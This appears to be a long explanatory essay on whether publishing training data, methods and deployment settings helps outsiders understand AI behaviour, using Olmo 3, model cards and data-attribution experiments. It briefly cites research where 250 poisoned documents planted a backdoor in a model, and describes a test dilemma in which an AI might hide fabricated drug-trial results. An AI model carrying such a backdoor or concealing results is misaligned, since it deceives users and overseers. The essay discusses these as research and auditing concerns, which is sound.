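# Does publishing an AI system's training data, methods and deployment settings help outsiders understand its behaviour?

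## What developers can publish about an AI system

A large language model is a computer program that produces text a fragment at a time, each time choosing a likely continuation of what came before. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are language models with extra training and a lot of additional software. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called the model's weights, until the output fits the training examples better. Any rules the model follows are contained in those weights, not written down by a person. Even a developer who has every file may be unable to explain a particular answer, and outsiders, meaning anyone who did not build the system, have much less information.

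Developers can publish the text a model learned from, the code that trained it and the instructions it receives in use, or they can write a document describing these things. Since 2018 researchers have proposed standard forms for such documents, and a few organisations now release almost everything they used. People hope to use this information to pick the right model for a job, repeat someone's results and check whether private text went into the training. They also hope to find out why a system misbehaves, which is much harder.

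### From raw text to chatbot

Following one model through its training is the easiest way to see what developers can publish. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is a convenient example because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe every stage in detail in *Olmo 3*. The model comes in two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights.

Pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, teaches a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. For Olmo 3, the team started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Filtering out spam, adult content, documents of unusual length and languages other than English left 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. The team then sorted the pages into 24 topics and 20 quality grades, and trained many tiny models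 on different mixes to find which scored best. In the final mix of 5.93 trillion tokens, web pages make up 76%, academic PDFs 14%, computer code 7%, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together 0.04%.

Any of these choices could affect how the model behaves, and nobody can determine them from the finished weights. For example, the team had 137 billion tokens of code and trained on 409 billion, so the average file was used about three times. Someone with only the list of sources would not know that. For this stage, a developer can publish the raw documents, the filters, the final blend, the training settings, the logs and the checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training).

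Mid-training is shorter than pretraining and uses more selectively chosen data. Olmo 3 was trained on another 100 billion tokens, with an emphasis on mathematics, code and question answering. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instructions and "thinking traces", or written-out chains of reasoning, to prepare the model for later training. A further stage used long documents to extend how much text the model can handle at once. An outsider who sees the finished assistant reason step by step might credit the last stage of training, but the behaviour could have started in mid-training, and there is no way to check without the mid-training data.

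What exists at this point is a base model, which continues text well but does not reliably behave like an assistant. Post-training turns it into one. Feuer (2026), in *Post-Training in the Open*, defines the term broadly, as everything developers do to a model after the initial training on the corpus. The "Think" version of Olmo 3, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, had three rounds of it:

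- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example prompts paired with the responses the developer wants.
- Preference tuning shows it pairs of responses, one better and one worse, and shifts it towards the better one. Ai2 used a method with the name direct preference optimisation, or DPO.
- Reinforcement learning (RL) has the model attempt problems, scores the attempts, and makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score is the reward signal. For a mathematics problem it can come from a program that checks the final answer.

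A developer could release the example conversations, the response pairs, the problems and the scoring code. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model trains on its own attempts at the problems, so outsiders would also need the saved attempts and their scores to know what text it learned from. Outsiders rarely get even the problems. Feuer, who works on post-training at the open lab Marin, complains that very little high-quality RL data is public.

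A published recipe can also leave out a lot of trial and error. Ettinger and colleagues tried four learning rates in parallel for supervised fine-tuning (the learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights). They explain that the theory of post-training is not developed enough to predict the right settings. A report that gave only the chosen learning rate would be accurate but would omit this search.

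Deploying a model involves further choices. The operator of a chatbot normally writes a system prompt, which is a block of instructions placed before the user's messages. The operator may also connect tools such as web search, keep a memory of earlier conversations, filter inputs and outputs, and route some requests to a different model. Sampling settings control how much chance enters the choice of each token. These choices and the serving software make up the deployment configuration, which an operator can change in an afternoon without changing the model's weights.

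Two copies of one model can therefore be different systems. In the week Olmo 3 was released, the developer Simon Willison tried the 32-billion-weight model both on Ai2's website and on his own machine, from an 18.14-gigabyte download (Willison, 2025, *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*). The download works out at about four and a half bits per weight, whereas Ai2 trained the model in sixteen. If the compressed copy made a mistake, the training data would be only one possible cause. Commercial products add more possible causes. A note to the rankings in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Sol, two closed models, "are scored as deployed systems with fallbacks". A fallback is typically a second model that takes over some requests, so the scores measure the whole system.

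### Documents, artefacts and settings

It helps to keep apart three kinds of disclosure that people tend to lump together as "transparency".

Developers can publish documents that describe an AI system. Datasheets cover a dataset, model cards cover a trained model, and system cards, which the makers of large chatbots now publish, usually report safety tests and safeguards at greater length. The developer decides what these documents include, and readers mostly have to trust them.

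Artefacts are the data, code, weights, checkpoints and logs themselves, rather than descriptions of them. A developer might report that 76% of a corpus is web pages, but someone who has the corpus can search it for a particular blog post, or remove the post and train again. Artefacts are harder to use than descriptions and harder to misrepresent, but they still need careful reading. Ettinger and colleagues explain in a footnote that their released training mixes are reconstructions of the data sampled during the actual runs. A document appears in the release if at least one of its tokens was used in training, so finding a page there does not prove that the model saw the whole page.

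The deployment configuration is separate from the training data and methods. Even a complete archive of a model's training will not contain a system prompt that a company wrote two years later. Publishing the current prompt may not be enough either, because an outsider needs the one in force when the chatbot gave the answer, and the prompt may have changed since.

### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

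Developers differ greatly in how much of a system they release. With a closed model, outsiders can send requests through an app or a programming interface and read whatever documents the company chooses to publish. With an open-weight model, they can also download the weights, run the model privately, examine its inner workings and train it further, but they generally cannot see how the weights were produced. According to *Apertus* (2025), a technical report on a Swiss model, developers of open-weight models often reveal very little about the training data beyond the number of tokens.

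Some developers withhold the base model as well as the training data. Ettinger and colleagues point out that Qwen 3 32B, a widely used open-weight model, has no released base model. Outsiders therefore cannot compare the model before and after post-training, which is about the simplest way to find out whether a behaviour came from pre-training or post-training.

A fully open model comes with weights, training data and code, and usually checkpoints. Examples include Olmo, Apertus and Marin. The Marin team posted the architecture, data and predicted results of a 535-billion-parameter model on GitHub while it was still training (Hall, 2026, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*). Such projects are exceptions. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable "open" releases and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. In Mozilla's ranking, the four highest-scoring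 models were closed and the next four were open-weight. Feuer estimates that Marin's 67-billion-parameter Snowball is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. The models that outsiders can examine most thoroughly are therefore seldom the most capable, and findings about them may not apply to more capable models.

### What Ai2 released with Olmo 3

Ai2 published Olmo 3 in November 2025. The release contains what Ai2 calls the "model flow", meaning every stage, checkpoint, piece of data and software dependency that went into making the model. The data for the Think version come in six parts.

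| Stage | Dataset | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Dolma 3 Mix | 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code, mathematics and encyclopaedias |
| Mid-training | Dolma 3 Dolmino Mix | 100 billion tokens of mathematics, code, question answering, instructions and thinking traces |
| Long-context extension | Dolma 3 Longmino Mix | 50 billion tokens (7B model) or 100 billion (32B model), mixing long documents with mid-training data |
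| Supervised fine-tuning | Dolci Think SFT | Prompts with worked answers, including long reasoning |
| Preference tuning | Dolci Think DPO | Pairs of better and worse responses |
| Reinforcement learning | Dolci Think RL | Hard prompts, some with answers a program can check |

Ai2 also released the larger pools from which it drew the first three mixes, including 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text for pretraining. It published the software for filtering, deduplication, training and testing, along with the training logs and checkpoints. Related models include Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without the visible reasoning, and Olmo 3 RL-Zero, which Ai2 trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model so that researchers can study how the earlier data affect that step.

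Most university groups could not afford to rerun all this, although they are allowed to. Training and evaluating the first 32-billion-weight Think model took about 56 days on 1,024 high-end processors. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million, which is low by industry standards. Ai2 included small sample mixes, of 150 billion tokens for pretraining and 10 billion for mid-training, for people with less computing power.

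Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, from November 2026, presents five small models and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints. Researchers can use the checkpoints to look for when an ability appears during training, or resume training from an earlier checkpoint with different data. The smallest model takes about a day to pretrain on one eight-processor machine. Nobody knows in advance whether an explanation that works for a model with 275 million weights also holds for one a hundred times larger.

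### Datasheets and model cards

The documents are older than any of these models, and their inventors designed them for other purposes. Timnit Gebru's team circulated a draft on datasheets in March 2018. In the published version, *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru and colleagues (2021) propose that datasets come with a sheet like the one supplied with every electronic component, which gives its operating characteristics, test results and recommended use. Their questions fall into seven groups: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. The questions include who paid for the dataset, whether the people in it consented, and whether there are tasks for which nobody should use it.

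"Datasheets for Datasets" has two main audiences. Gebru and colleagues want dataset creators to think harder about their work, so they oppose having software fill in the answers. They want dataset users to make better choices and avoid misuse. They also present datasheets as a way to increase accountability, reduce unwanted bias in models and make results easier to reproduce. Their premise is that a dataset's characteristics "fundamentally influence a model's behavior", but they offer no way to trace a particular behaviour back to its source in the data. They concede that creators cannot foresee every use, and that spotting bias often requires demographic information creators do not have.

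Model cards followed within the year. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed them in response to failures that came to light only after companies had deployed their systems. Its leading example is the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, who discovered that commercial face recognition systems could not detect her face. A model card is a one- or two-page record with nine sections: model details, intended use, relevant factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats. The most important part is the breakdown of test results by group, which shows when a system with a good average result does badly for a particular group, such as darker-skinned women.

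Mitchell and colleagues expected a two-page model card to help policymakers understand how a system might fail and organisations make better decisions about adopting it. People affected by a model could use the card to "better understand how it works" or to seek remedies. But the template is weakest on how the model was trained, which outsiders would need to know to explain its behaviour. Mitchell and colleagues begin the entry for training data by acknowledging that the information "may not be possible to provide in practice", and they tell companies they need not reveal proprietary training techniques. A fully completed card could therefore show that a model fails for some group without indicating why.

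Both formats also come from a time when a typical model did one job. The worked examples in the model card paper are a smile detector and a detector of toxic comments. *EvalCards* (2025), a later proposal for reporting test results, finds that model cards have no dedicated place for the safety evaluations that general-purpose models require, and that datasheets do not bring together a model's results or test conditions.

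### Who the outsiders are

Outsiders need different information, so a disclosure that helps one can be useless to another. A user who has received a wrong answer wants to know whether to trust the next one. A person whose writing or medical details might be in the training data wants to know whether they are, which a searchable corpus may show but a model card cannot. Auditors need evidence that a system meets a standard, and regulators need to know what they can demand and whom to hold responsible when things go wrong.

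Developers who build on someone else's model worry about the problems they might inherit from it. Willison cites research by the AI company Anthropic in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for unwanted behaviour, in a large model. He notes that outsiders cannot audit the training data of most open-weight models for such documents.

Independent researchers are most likely to ask why an AI system behaves as it does. They may want to know where an ability came from, or whether a high test score reflects skill or contamination (the presence of test questions in the training data). They are also the only group likely to have the skills and computers to do much with six trillion tokens of training data. If openness helps ordinary users, it will mostly be through findings that researchers share.

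### Ai2's claim

In its launch announcement, *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 invites people to inspect the model's written reasoning and trace its behaviours "back to the data and training decisions that produced them". It suggests asking the model a general-knowledge question and then opening OlmoTrace, a tool that searches the training data for text matching the answer. Ai2 writes that this way "you can see not only what the model is doing, but why".

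In November 2026 Ai2 credited its open artefacts with helping independent researchers find unintended behaviours, gaps in medical knowledge, the origins of some reasoning and the reuse of human-written text. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI*, an essay on US policy, calls a fully open model "essential" to the outside findings it describes, because other researchers can examine the evidence and reproduce the work. Ai2 has an obvious interest in making this claim. Its list also combines discovering problems with explaining them. A researcher can discover a gap in a model's medical knowledge by asking it medical questions, but finding the cause takes much more than that.

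The word "produced" makes the 2025 announcement's claim causal, meaning that different data or training decisions would have led to different behaviour. A passage in the training data that resembles an answer may be where the model learned it, but the model could equally have learned it from many other pages. Finding out requires removing the suspect material, training again and checking whether the behaviour changes, which researchers call ablation. Ai2's release gives outsiders what they need to try this, if they can pay for the computers.

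## How reproducing a system differs from explaining it

When Ai2 invites people to trace a model's behaviour back to its training data, it offers them more than access to files. An outsider might want any of four things from a release, and they get harder roughly in this order:

- to describe what went in, meaning the sources, filters, training stages and settings
- to reproduce the system, by running the published recipe again and getting the same result
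- to predict what the system will do with inputs nobody has tried on it
- to give a causal explanation of a failure, meaning an account of which change to the data, training or configuration would have prevented it

Describing a system, reproducing it, predicting its failures and explaining them are different tasks, and being able to do one doesn't guarantee being able to do the next. A datasheet can describe a dataset very well without supplying the data needed to train a model. Someone who has rerun a training recipe has a copy of the system and can test any input on it, but has no list of the inputs it will get wrong. People who use a system every day may know exactly which requests it will get wrong without knowing what in the training caused the errors.

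### A thousand loans

Suppose a bank trains a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, on 1,000 past loans. Each record shows whether the borrower had a high income and whether they wore a suit to the interview. Five hundred borrowers had both and repaid, and the other 500 had neither and defaulted. The rules "lend to people with high incomes" and "lend to people in suits" both fit every record.

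The classifier is very simple. It codes yes as +1 and no as −1, multiplies each feature by a weight, and approves the loan if the total is above zero:

$$\text{score} = w_1 \times \text{income} + w_2 \times \text{suit}$$

Training starts with two small random weights, set by the random seed (the number that fixes the chance elements of a run). For each record, it then adjusts each weight by an amount that depends on the error and the value of that weight's feature. Since income and suit have the same value in every record, both weights get the same adjustment each time. They rise together, and the difference between them stays at its initial value.

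Say seed A gives starting weights of 0.03 for income and −0.01 for the suit, and seed B gives the same numbers the other way round. If training adds 5 to each weight, the finished classifiers score applicants like this:

| Applicant | Score with seed A | Score with seed B |
|---|---|---|
| High income, suit | +10.02 | +10.02 |
| Low income, no suit | −10.02 | −10.02 |
| High income, no suit | +0.04 | −0.04 |
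| Low income, suit | −0.04 | +0.04 |

Both classifiers get all 1,000 records right. Where the features disagree, the seed A classifier follows income and the seed B classifier follows the suit.

Suppose the bank used seed B and publishes the records, the code and the seed. Anyone with a laptop can rebuild the identical classifier. They can check it against every record, find no errors, and still not know that it will turn down a well-paid nurse who came to the interview in her uniform. They would have to test it on a case in which income and clothing point to different decisions, and the data contain no such case.

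If a model has only two weights, a reader can work out by hand how it will treat new cases. Olmo 3 has billions of weights, none labelled with what it does, so someone has to think of new cases and run the model on them. The published records help with choosing those cases, because a reader who notices that two columns in the data are identical knows to test cases where they differ.

### What counts as reproducing a model

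For real models, "the same result" needs a definition. Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues (2026), in *Project Greenhouse*, supply a fairly exact one. Their group at the University of Waterloo trains small models that reorder search results, and in October 2026 they described training as a graph. The points are artefacts, such as a corpus, a set of examples or a set of weights. The arrows are computations that turn some artefacts into others, and each arrow carries its code and settings. Pretraining is an arrow from a corpus to a set of weights. Fine-tuning is an arrow that starts from two points, those weights and a set of examples, and ends at new weights. (Because an arrow can have several starting points, mathematicians would call this a hypergraph.)

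Lin and colleagues call a model "fully open and sovereign" if all the materials and steps used to produce it are public and free of proprietary dependencies. A model fine-tuned from downloaded weights fails this test if the corpus used to train those weights is secret, however open the fine-tuning was. The tracing has to stop somewhere, since web text comes from many authors, and Lin and colleagues stop at datasets that researchers commonly accept. They leave open whether a public dataset still counts as open if a proprietary model wrote it.

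Reproducing a model means repeating the process that made it. Lin and colleagues at Waterloo treat this as separate from openness. If a company shares its data and code with a partner under a confidentiality agreement, the partner may be able to reproduce the results even though the data and code are not open. A public recipe, however, might not work. In one set of experiments, the group started from a checkpoint shared by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and trusted that his public code produces it.

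They want a rerun to support the same claims, for example by producing benchmark scores "within a reasonable range of variation", though they admit that words like "reasonable" are weasel terms. They don't ask for identical weights, because even with the same inputs, code and seed, differences in hardware and software, and operations that vary from run to run, will probably lead to different numbers.

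In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) takes a stricter view, arguing that computers are deterministic, so any failure to reproduce a result comes from poor engineering. That is true of the loan classifier, but an outsider who wanted to repeat Olmo 3 exactly would need matching hardware and software at every level. Even if developers could meet Kroll's standard, outsiders will mostly have to work with the looser one.

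The looser standard makes sense for building search tools but works poorly for explaining failures. The seed A and seed B classifiers count as perfect reproductions of each other on a benchmark drawn from the bank's records, yet they give opposite results for the nurse. Researchers have also measured variation between runs of large models.

Lin and colleagues want to know, among other things, whether a model that states a fact memorised it from the corpus or inferred it from other facts, which nobody can settle without the corpus. They grant that "transparency alone is insufficient" to explain a model, but access to the corpus lets researchers carry out controlled interventions, such as retraining the model without some of the data. They also call removing unacceptable data and retraining a "straightforward" solution, though they add that nobody can guarantee the new model will be as good.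 Retraining a model the size of Olmo 3 would also be expensive.

### The effect of a piece of training data

The idea of removing data and retraining also gives an exact meaning to the claim that some of the data caused a behaviour. Let D be all the training data, S the part under suspicion, r the random seed, and b a number that measures the behaviour. The effect of S on b is

$$\text{effect}(S, b) = \operatorname{average}_r\, b(D, r) \;-\; \operatorname{average}_r\, b(D \setminus S, r)$$

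One way to measure how a subset S of the training data affects a model's behaviour is to train the model many times on all the data, with a different seed each time, and average the behaviour, then do the same without S and subtract the second average from the first. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) calls this difference mean influence.

The bank example shows why averaging over seeds matters. Let b be 1 if the classifier approves the nurse and 0 if it doesn't. With the original 1,000 records, half of all seeds produce a classifier that approves her, so b averages 0.5. Adding a set S of 20 records, all of well-paid borrowers without suits who repaid, pushes the income weight up and the suit weight down. After enough training, every seed then produces a classifier that approves her, so the average rises to 1 and the effect of S is 0.5. Someone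 who trained only with seed A would see her approved with or without S and conclude that S had no effect. Someone who trained only with seed B would see her approved only when S was included and conclude that S fully determined the decision.

Reading the data cannot replace retraining, because the second average is about models that nobody has trained yet, so even a complete release would not contain them. Reading S is also a poor way to guess the answer, since the effect of S depends on what else is in D. If the 20 new records are split into two batches of ten, removing either batch has an effect of zero because the other is sufficient, while removing both has an effect of 0.5. Someone reading either batch would find ten obviously relevant records, with no sign that removing them would change nothing. This is probably the usual situation in a corpus of web pages, where the same fact may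 appear thousands of times.

Comparing only average predictions can miss changes in how much predictions vary between training runs. In a small artificial test, Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained networks to fit a curve to data points. Removing one point shifted the average prediction the most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made the predictions vary far more from run to run. Someone worried about rare failures might care more about the second point, but a comparison of averages would rank it lower. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore suggest comparing the whole spread of outcomes.

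Retraining a model many times to measure the effect of individual training examples usually takes far too much computation, so researchers estimate those effects instead. Influence functions use calculus to estimate how the finished weights would shift if one example counted slightly less. The textbook derivation assumes that training has a single best solution and finds it, which is unrealistic for neural networks. Unrolled differentiation follows an example's effect through each step of the actual training run. It tends to be more accurate but requires more computation.

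These estimates can be very good. *MAGIC* (2025) presents a method for predicting how a Gemma-2B language model's test performance would change if a random 1% of its instruction data were removed. The predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the results of real retraining, while existing methods did no better than guessing. Unlike the formula, which averages over fresh training runs, the method estimates how one specific model would have behaved with other data. That may be more useful for a complaint about a deployed system, since one particular classifier turned the nurse down. Still, the suspect material in a real failure is rarely a random 1%, and the result covers only instruction data, not a pretraining corpus.

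Researchers also can't tell whether an estimate is good without some retraining. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) describes a typical check. The researchers picked 100 test items that models classified correctly under all five seeds. For each item, they removed the training examples that a method ranked as most influential, retrained with three seeds, and checked whether the retrained models misclassified the item.

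*MathaMAGICal* (2026), from November, continues the practice, with 48 real removals for each window of training. One of its results shows how much the choice of b matters. From the first window to the last, the effects of removing data shrank by a factor of 44, but the model's remaining error shrank by a factor of about 600. Relative to that error, the effects grew from 0.08% to about 1.1%. The absolute effects alone could suggest that the data stop mattering once the model has the skill.

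### Whether the recipe is already the explanation

It may be too much to ask for an explanation that goes beyond the training recipe. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue that the recipe is the best understanding of a network that anyone currently has. In under 100 lines of code, a programmer can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students can learn what those lines do. The trained network has millions of weights, and researchers can inspect every one of them without being able to say how the network tells a cat from a dog.

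They argue that understanding requires compression, meaning a description short enough for a person to hold in mind. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a similarly short set of rules for playing Go well. Recognising everyday objects may be even harder to compress, because it depends on a huge number of particular facts that no formula can shorten. Their example is balloons, which are made of rubber or foil and are often held by children or clowns. Most of what a trained network contains comes from a complicated world through its training data, so the parts a person can grasp are the architecture, the learning rule and the objective. Those are also the parts that let engineers build a different system.

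If this is right, a developer who publishes the recipe has published the part of the system that people can understand. But the bank's recipe is only a few lines that anyone can understand, and it doesn't show whether the classifier relies on income or on suits. Lillicrap and Kording concede that there is no straightforward way to communicate the data. You could describe every image to another person, and they still would not grasp the whole. Most questions about failures are about what the system learned from the data.

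In a footnote to *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), the philosopher of science Kathleen Creel observes that a machine-learning system involves at least two algorithms, the one that guides the learning and the one that the system ends up with. Lillicrap and Kording are describing the learning algorithm, while the nurse's complaint is about the learned one.

People can sometimes work out what algorithm a network has learned. *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* (2019) describes how two researchers, Gonçalves and Welchman, trained a network to judge depth from pairs of images, as two eyes do, which requires matching points between the images. By tracing the strength and sign of the connections in the network's weights, they arrived at a short and surprising description of how it works. It mainly suppresses wrong matches instead of looking for right ones. Lillicrap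 and Kording could answer that some domains are simple enough for this and language isn't one of them, but they accept that people may eventually understand networks trained on large collections of photographs.

Researchers have long had complete information about some artificial networks. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) considers networks for which they know every connection, the activity of every unit, the learning rule and the entire history of training examples. No release could contain more than that, yet the question in the paper is still what it would mean to understand such a network.

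### Seeing a system without knowing it

Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries it out, and run transparency is knowing what happened on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the data. She argues that you can have any of them without the others.

Her examples make this fairly convincing. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, ran the same calculation through two standard software packages and found previously unknown coding errors. They already knew which calculation they wanted, so the transparency they had lacked was structural. Cosmic rays can flip bits in a balloon-borne telescope, and reading the code would not reveal it. Someone could in principle trace how every unit in a deep neural network responds to an image and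 still not know why the network classified it correctly.

Creel deliberately leaves secrecy out of her account and focuses on the opacity that remains for skilled people who already have access. By her scheme, a release like Olmo 3's provides a lot of run transparency about training, through its data, logs and checkpoints. That can matter, because the seed that decided the nurse's case is a fact about a run. The release also gives outsiders the learning algorithm, but it doesn't give anyone the algorithm the model learned. If the complaint is about one answer from a chatbot, the relevant run is that conversation, which isn't in the training archive. Creel advises deciding which kind of transparency a task needs and pursuing that kind. Full transparency may be impossible, but partial transparency is often enough.

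In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), Ananny and Crawford reject the assumption that seeing a system means being able to know how it works and govern it. They list ten limitations of transparency as an ideal. An organisation can release so many records that the important one gets lost. Disclosure leaves individuals to find and interpret the information. It may also achieve nothing if those it exposes are too powerful to care. Ananny and Crawford would rather study a system together with the people and institutions around it than look inside it.

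Some of this criticism is hard to dispute. Greif points out in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that "transparent" can describe a system or the position of the person looking at it. A public corpus is not transparent to someone with only a laptop and a few hours to study it. *Socially meaningful transparency in data-based systems* builds on Ananny and Crawford's suggestion that the limits of transparency are "openings", and proposes accounts of public-sector systems that would be useful to different groups of people.

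The criticism that seeing a system is not the same as understanding it applies mainly to inspecting it. Outsiders with a fully open model can also remove something from its training, retrain it and compare the results. This is a decent reply to the criticism for those who can afford it, but it gives them no power over the system's owner. A researcher who proves that the bank's classifier relies on suits still cannot make the bank replace it.

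### Holding the builders responsible

Kroll worries that describing systems as opaque lets companies avoid responsibility. He considers it a category error to call a system inscrutable, because people chose to build and use it, and they must have had some reason to believe it was fit for the job. Outsiders can demand that reason. He thinks disclosing source code or data is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for understanding a system. He would rather see how the designers chose their requirements, which alternatives they rejected, and how they know that the system does what they wanted.

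He would also measure a system's behaviour from outside. In his example, the news organisation ProPublica audited COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use in bail decisions, and found that Black arrestees wrongly received high-risk ratings nearly twice as often as white arrestees. That comparison requires the scores and a record of who was later arrested again, but not a training recipe.

Kroll also discusses a credit model that has learned to judge borrowers by their clothes. People who dress well may also earn more, but their clothes don't make them creditworthy, so a proper validation process should reject the model. This seems right. Somebody at the bank should have asked how the model treats borrowers whose clothes don't match their income, and a record of the design process would show that nobody did. A regulator who has to assign blame may need no further explanation.

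Kroll's position is weaker where nobody can write down the requirements. He answers the objection that some systems are too complex by saying that aircraft are complex too, yet their makers give robust guarantees of safety. But aircraft engineers start with properties that must always hold, such as that a pilot's control always moves the right surface, and they design and test for those. No such list covers everything a general-purpose chatbot might say. Kroll would probably call it malpractice to deploy a system without one. Even if he is right, establishing who is at fault doesn't show which part of the training led to a bad answer. He accepts that the mechanisms of systems built by learning from data are hard to understand, and that understanding them may take careful experiments or new data.

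### Weak links between model and world

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), Emily Sullivan argues that when scientists fail to learn about the world from an opaque model, the main obstacle is "link uncertainty" rather than the opacity itself. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence connecting what the model does to the phenomenon it is supposed to be about. Her argument can sound like a reason not to study a model's internals at all.

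Sullivan compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque. The first classifies photographs of moles as cancerous or healthy. Doctors already know a great deal about how melanoma looks, so the model can add to their understanding. The second, Deep Patient, predicts 78 medical conditions from hospital records, but the supporting evidence is patchier. The third predicts people's sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Its developers took its success as support for a theory about prenatal hormones, although many of the features it tracked reflected grooming and photo conventions. Because the models are equally opaque but differ in how much understanding they provide, she concludes that the difference comes from how well evidence links each model to what it predicts.

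She writes about how people use models to understand skin cancer or segregation. She explicitly separates this from understanding the model itself, which she grants black boxes can hinder. Her argument therefore doesn't show that outsiders could explain a system's failures without information about how it works.

The two kinds of understanding also probably cannot be separated as cleanly as Sullivan's argument requires. Deep Patient was unexpectedly bad at predicting uncomplicated diabetes. Its makers suspected that the frequency of screening tests was a poor signal, because diabetes screening often happens at routine check-ups. Sullivan takes this as a sign that the model partly tracks doctors' decisions to order a test, and so as a case of link uncertainty. But what the model tracks is also a fact about the model, and until someone establishes which features a model relies on, nobody knows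 which link needs evidence.

In a later restatement, Sullivan emphasises the "higher-level abstract features that the model relies on" and how well outside evidence supports them. That version is easier to accept, and it applies directly to the bank. Economists may have excellent evidence that suits don't make people repay their loans, but it doesn't help the nurse until somebody tests the classifier and finds that it relies on suits.

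## Experiments on how far training data and recipe fix behaviour

Since 2024, several teams have changed one thing in a language model's data or training and measured the effect on its behaviour, mostly using small models. Access to the data let them answer questions that nobody could have answered without it. But they found that the same recipe can produce models that behave differently, and that some datasets have effects nobody would predict from reading them.

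### Invented facts about Mars

Ai2 released its earlier OLMo models with their training data, saved checkpoints and a record of the text used at each training step. Chang, Park and colleagues resumed training from these checkpoints, with one deliberate change, to observe how a model learns facts (*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, 2024).

The researchers needed facts that the model could not have already learned, so they had GPT-4 write passages about imaginary subjects, such as the Zorgon-Calidus government of Mars. Every 100 training steps, they replaced a little of the ordinary data with these passages. Some passages appeared ten times verbatim, some appeared in a new paraphrase each time, and some appeared once. The researchers then tracked the probability the model gave to the correct ending of each of 1,800 test sentences. The easiest test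 sentences repeated text from a passage word for word, and the hardest required combining information from several sentences in a passage.

After each appearance, the probability of the right ending jumped within a few steps, then sank as training moved on to other text. Chang and colleagues conclude that a model learns a fact through many small gains, each partly lost before the next one. The loss follows a simple pattern. If R is the share of the gain that remains, then between t₁ and t₂ steps after the peak it changes by roughly

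$$\Delta R \approx -a \log\left(\frac{t_2}{t_1}\right)$$

The model therefore loses as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. A larger *a* means faster forgetting. These are the values for the model with 7 billion weights, restarted at three points in its training:

| Test and wording of the passages | After 170 billion tokens | After 500 billion | After 1.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
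| Exact sentence, same words each time | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Exact sentence, paraphrased | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Combined sentences, same words each time | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Combined sentences, paraphrased | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

Passages repeated exactly produced larger immediate gains than paraphrased ones but were usually forgotten faster, and after 2,000 steps the two were about level. The difference in forgetting reverses in the bottom right corner of the table.

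Forgetting also depends on the batch size, the number of text sequences the model processes in each training step. The model forgot faster when the team cut the batch size from 2,048 to 128. They estimated that, with the larger batch, it would take dozens of times more text for the model to forget a new fact completely. They infer that there is a "learnability threshold", a maximum interval between appearances of a fact. If the interval is longer, the model forgets what it gained from each appearance before the next one and never learns the fact, however long training lasts. This is still a hypothesis, and the threshold probably differs between kinds of fact.

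Finding a page in the training corpus is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the model learned its contents. Whether the model learned a fact depends on how often it recurs, at what intervals and in what wording, and on the batch size. A datasheet would normally give none of these details, but a full release lets outsiders count how often a fact appears. If an open model doesn't know about a rare disease, for example, a researcher can check whether the training data rarely mentions it, which is one plausible explanation.

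In Ai2's *Studying how models learn* (2025), Minjoon Seo, one of the researchers, says that no other "sufficiently good" model came with its training data and intermediate checkpoints. Pythia, a 2023 suite of models, also came with both, though he may not consider it good enough. He is right that the experiment would have been impossible on an ordinary open-weight model.

### The same fine-tuning on different foundations

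In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tested what a model chooses, rather than what it knows as in the Mars experiment, and whether choices learned in pretraining survive later stages of training. They took 500 billion tokens from the corpus behind Olmo 3 and selected about a tenth of the documents, consisting of everything a classifier rated harmful and an equal amount of harmless text. For each selected document, another model wrote a short first-person comment based on a written list of values, which they call a constitution. The comments average 53 tokens and make up about half a percent of the training data.

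The team trained several models with 3 billion weights. One had no comments in its training data, one had them throughout pretraining, and one had the same comments only at the end. The team then fine-tuned every model identically on 300,000 conversations.

The team compared the models on moral dilemmas that none of the training had covered. In one, an AI system discovers that someone has fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug, and must either report this or hide it so that patients keep the drug. The model trained with comments from the start preferred the risky option about 18 percentage points less often than the model trained without comments. Adding the comments at the end did not produce this improvement. The early comments also shifted the models' top values from learning and creativity to truthfulness and justice.

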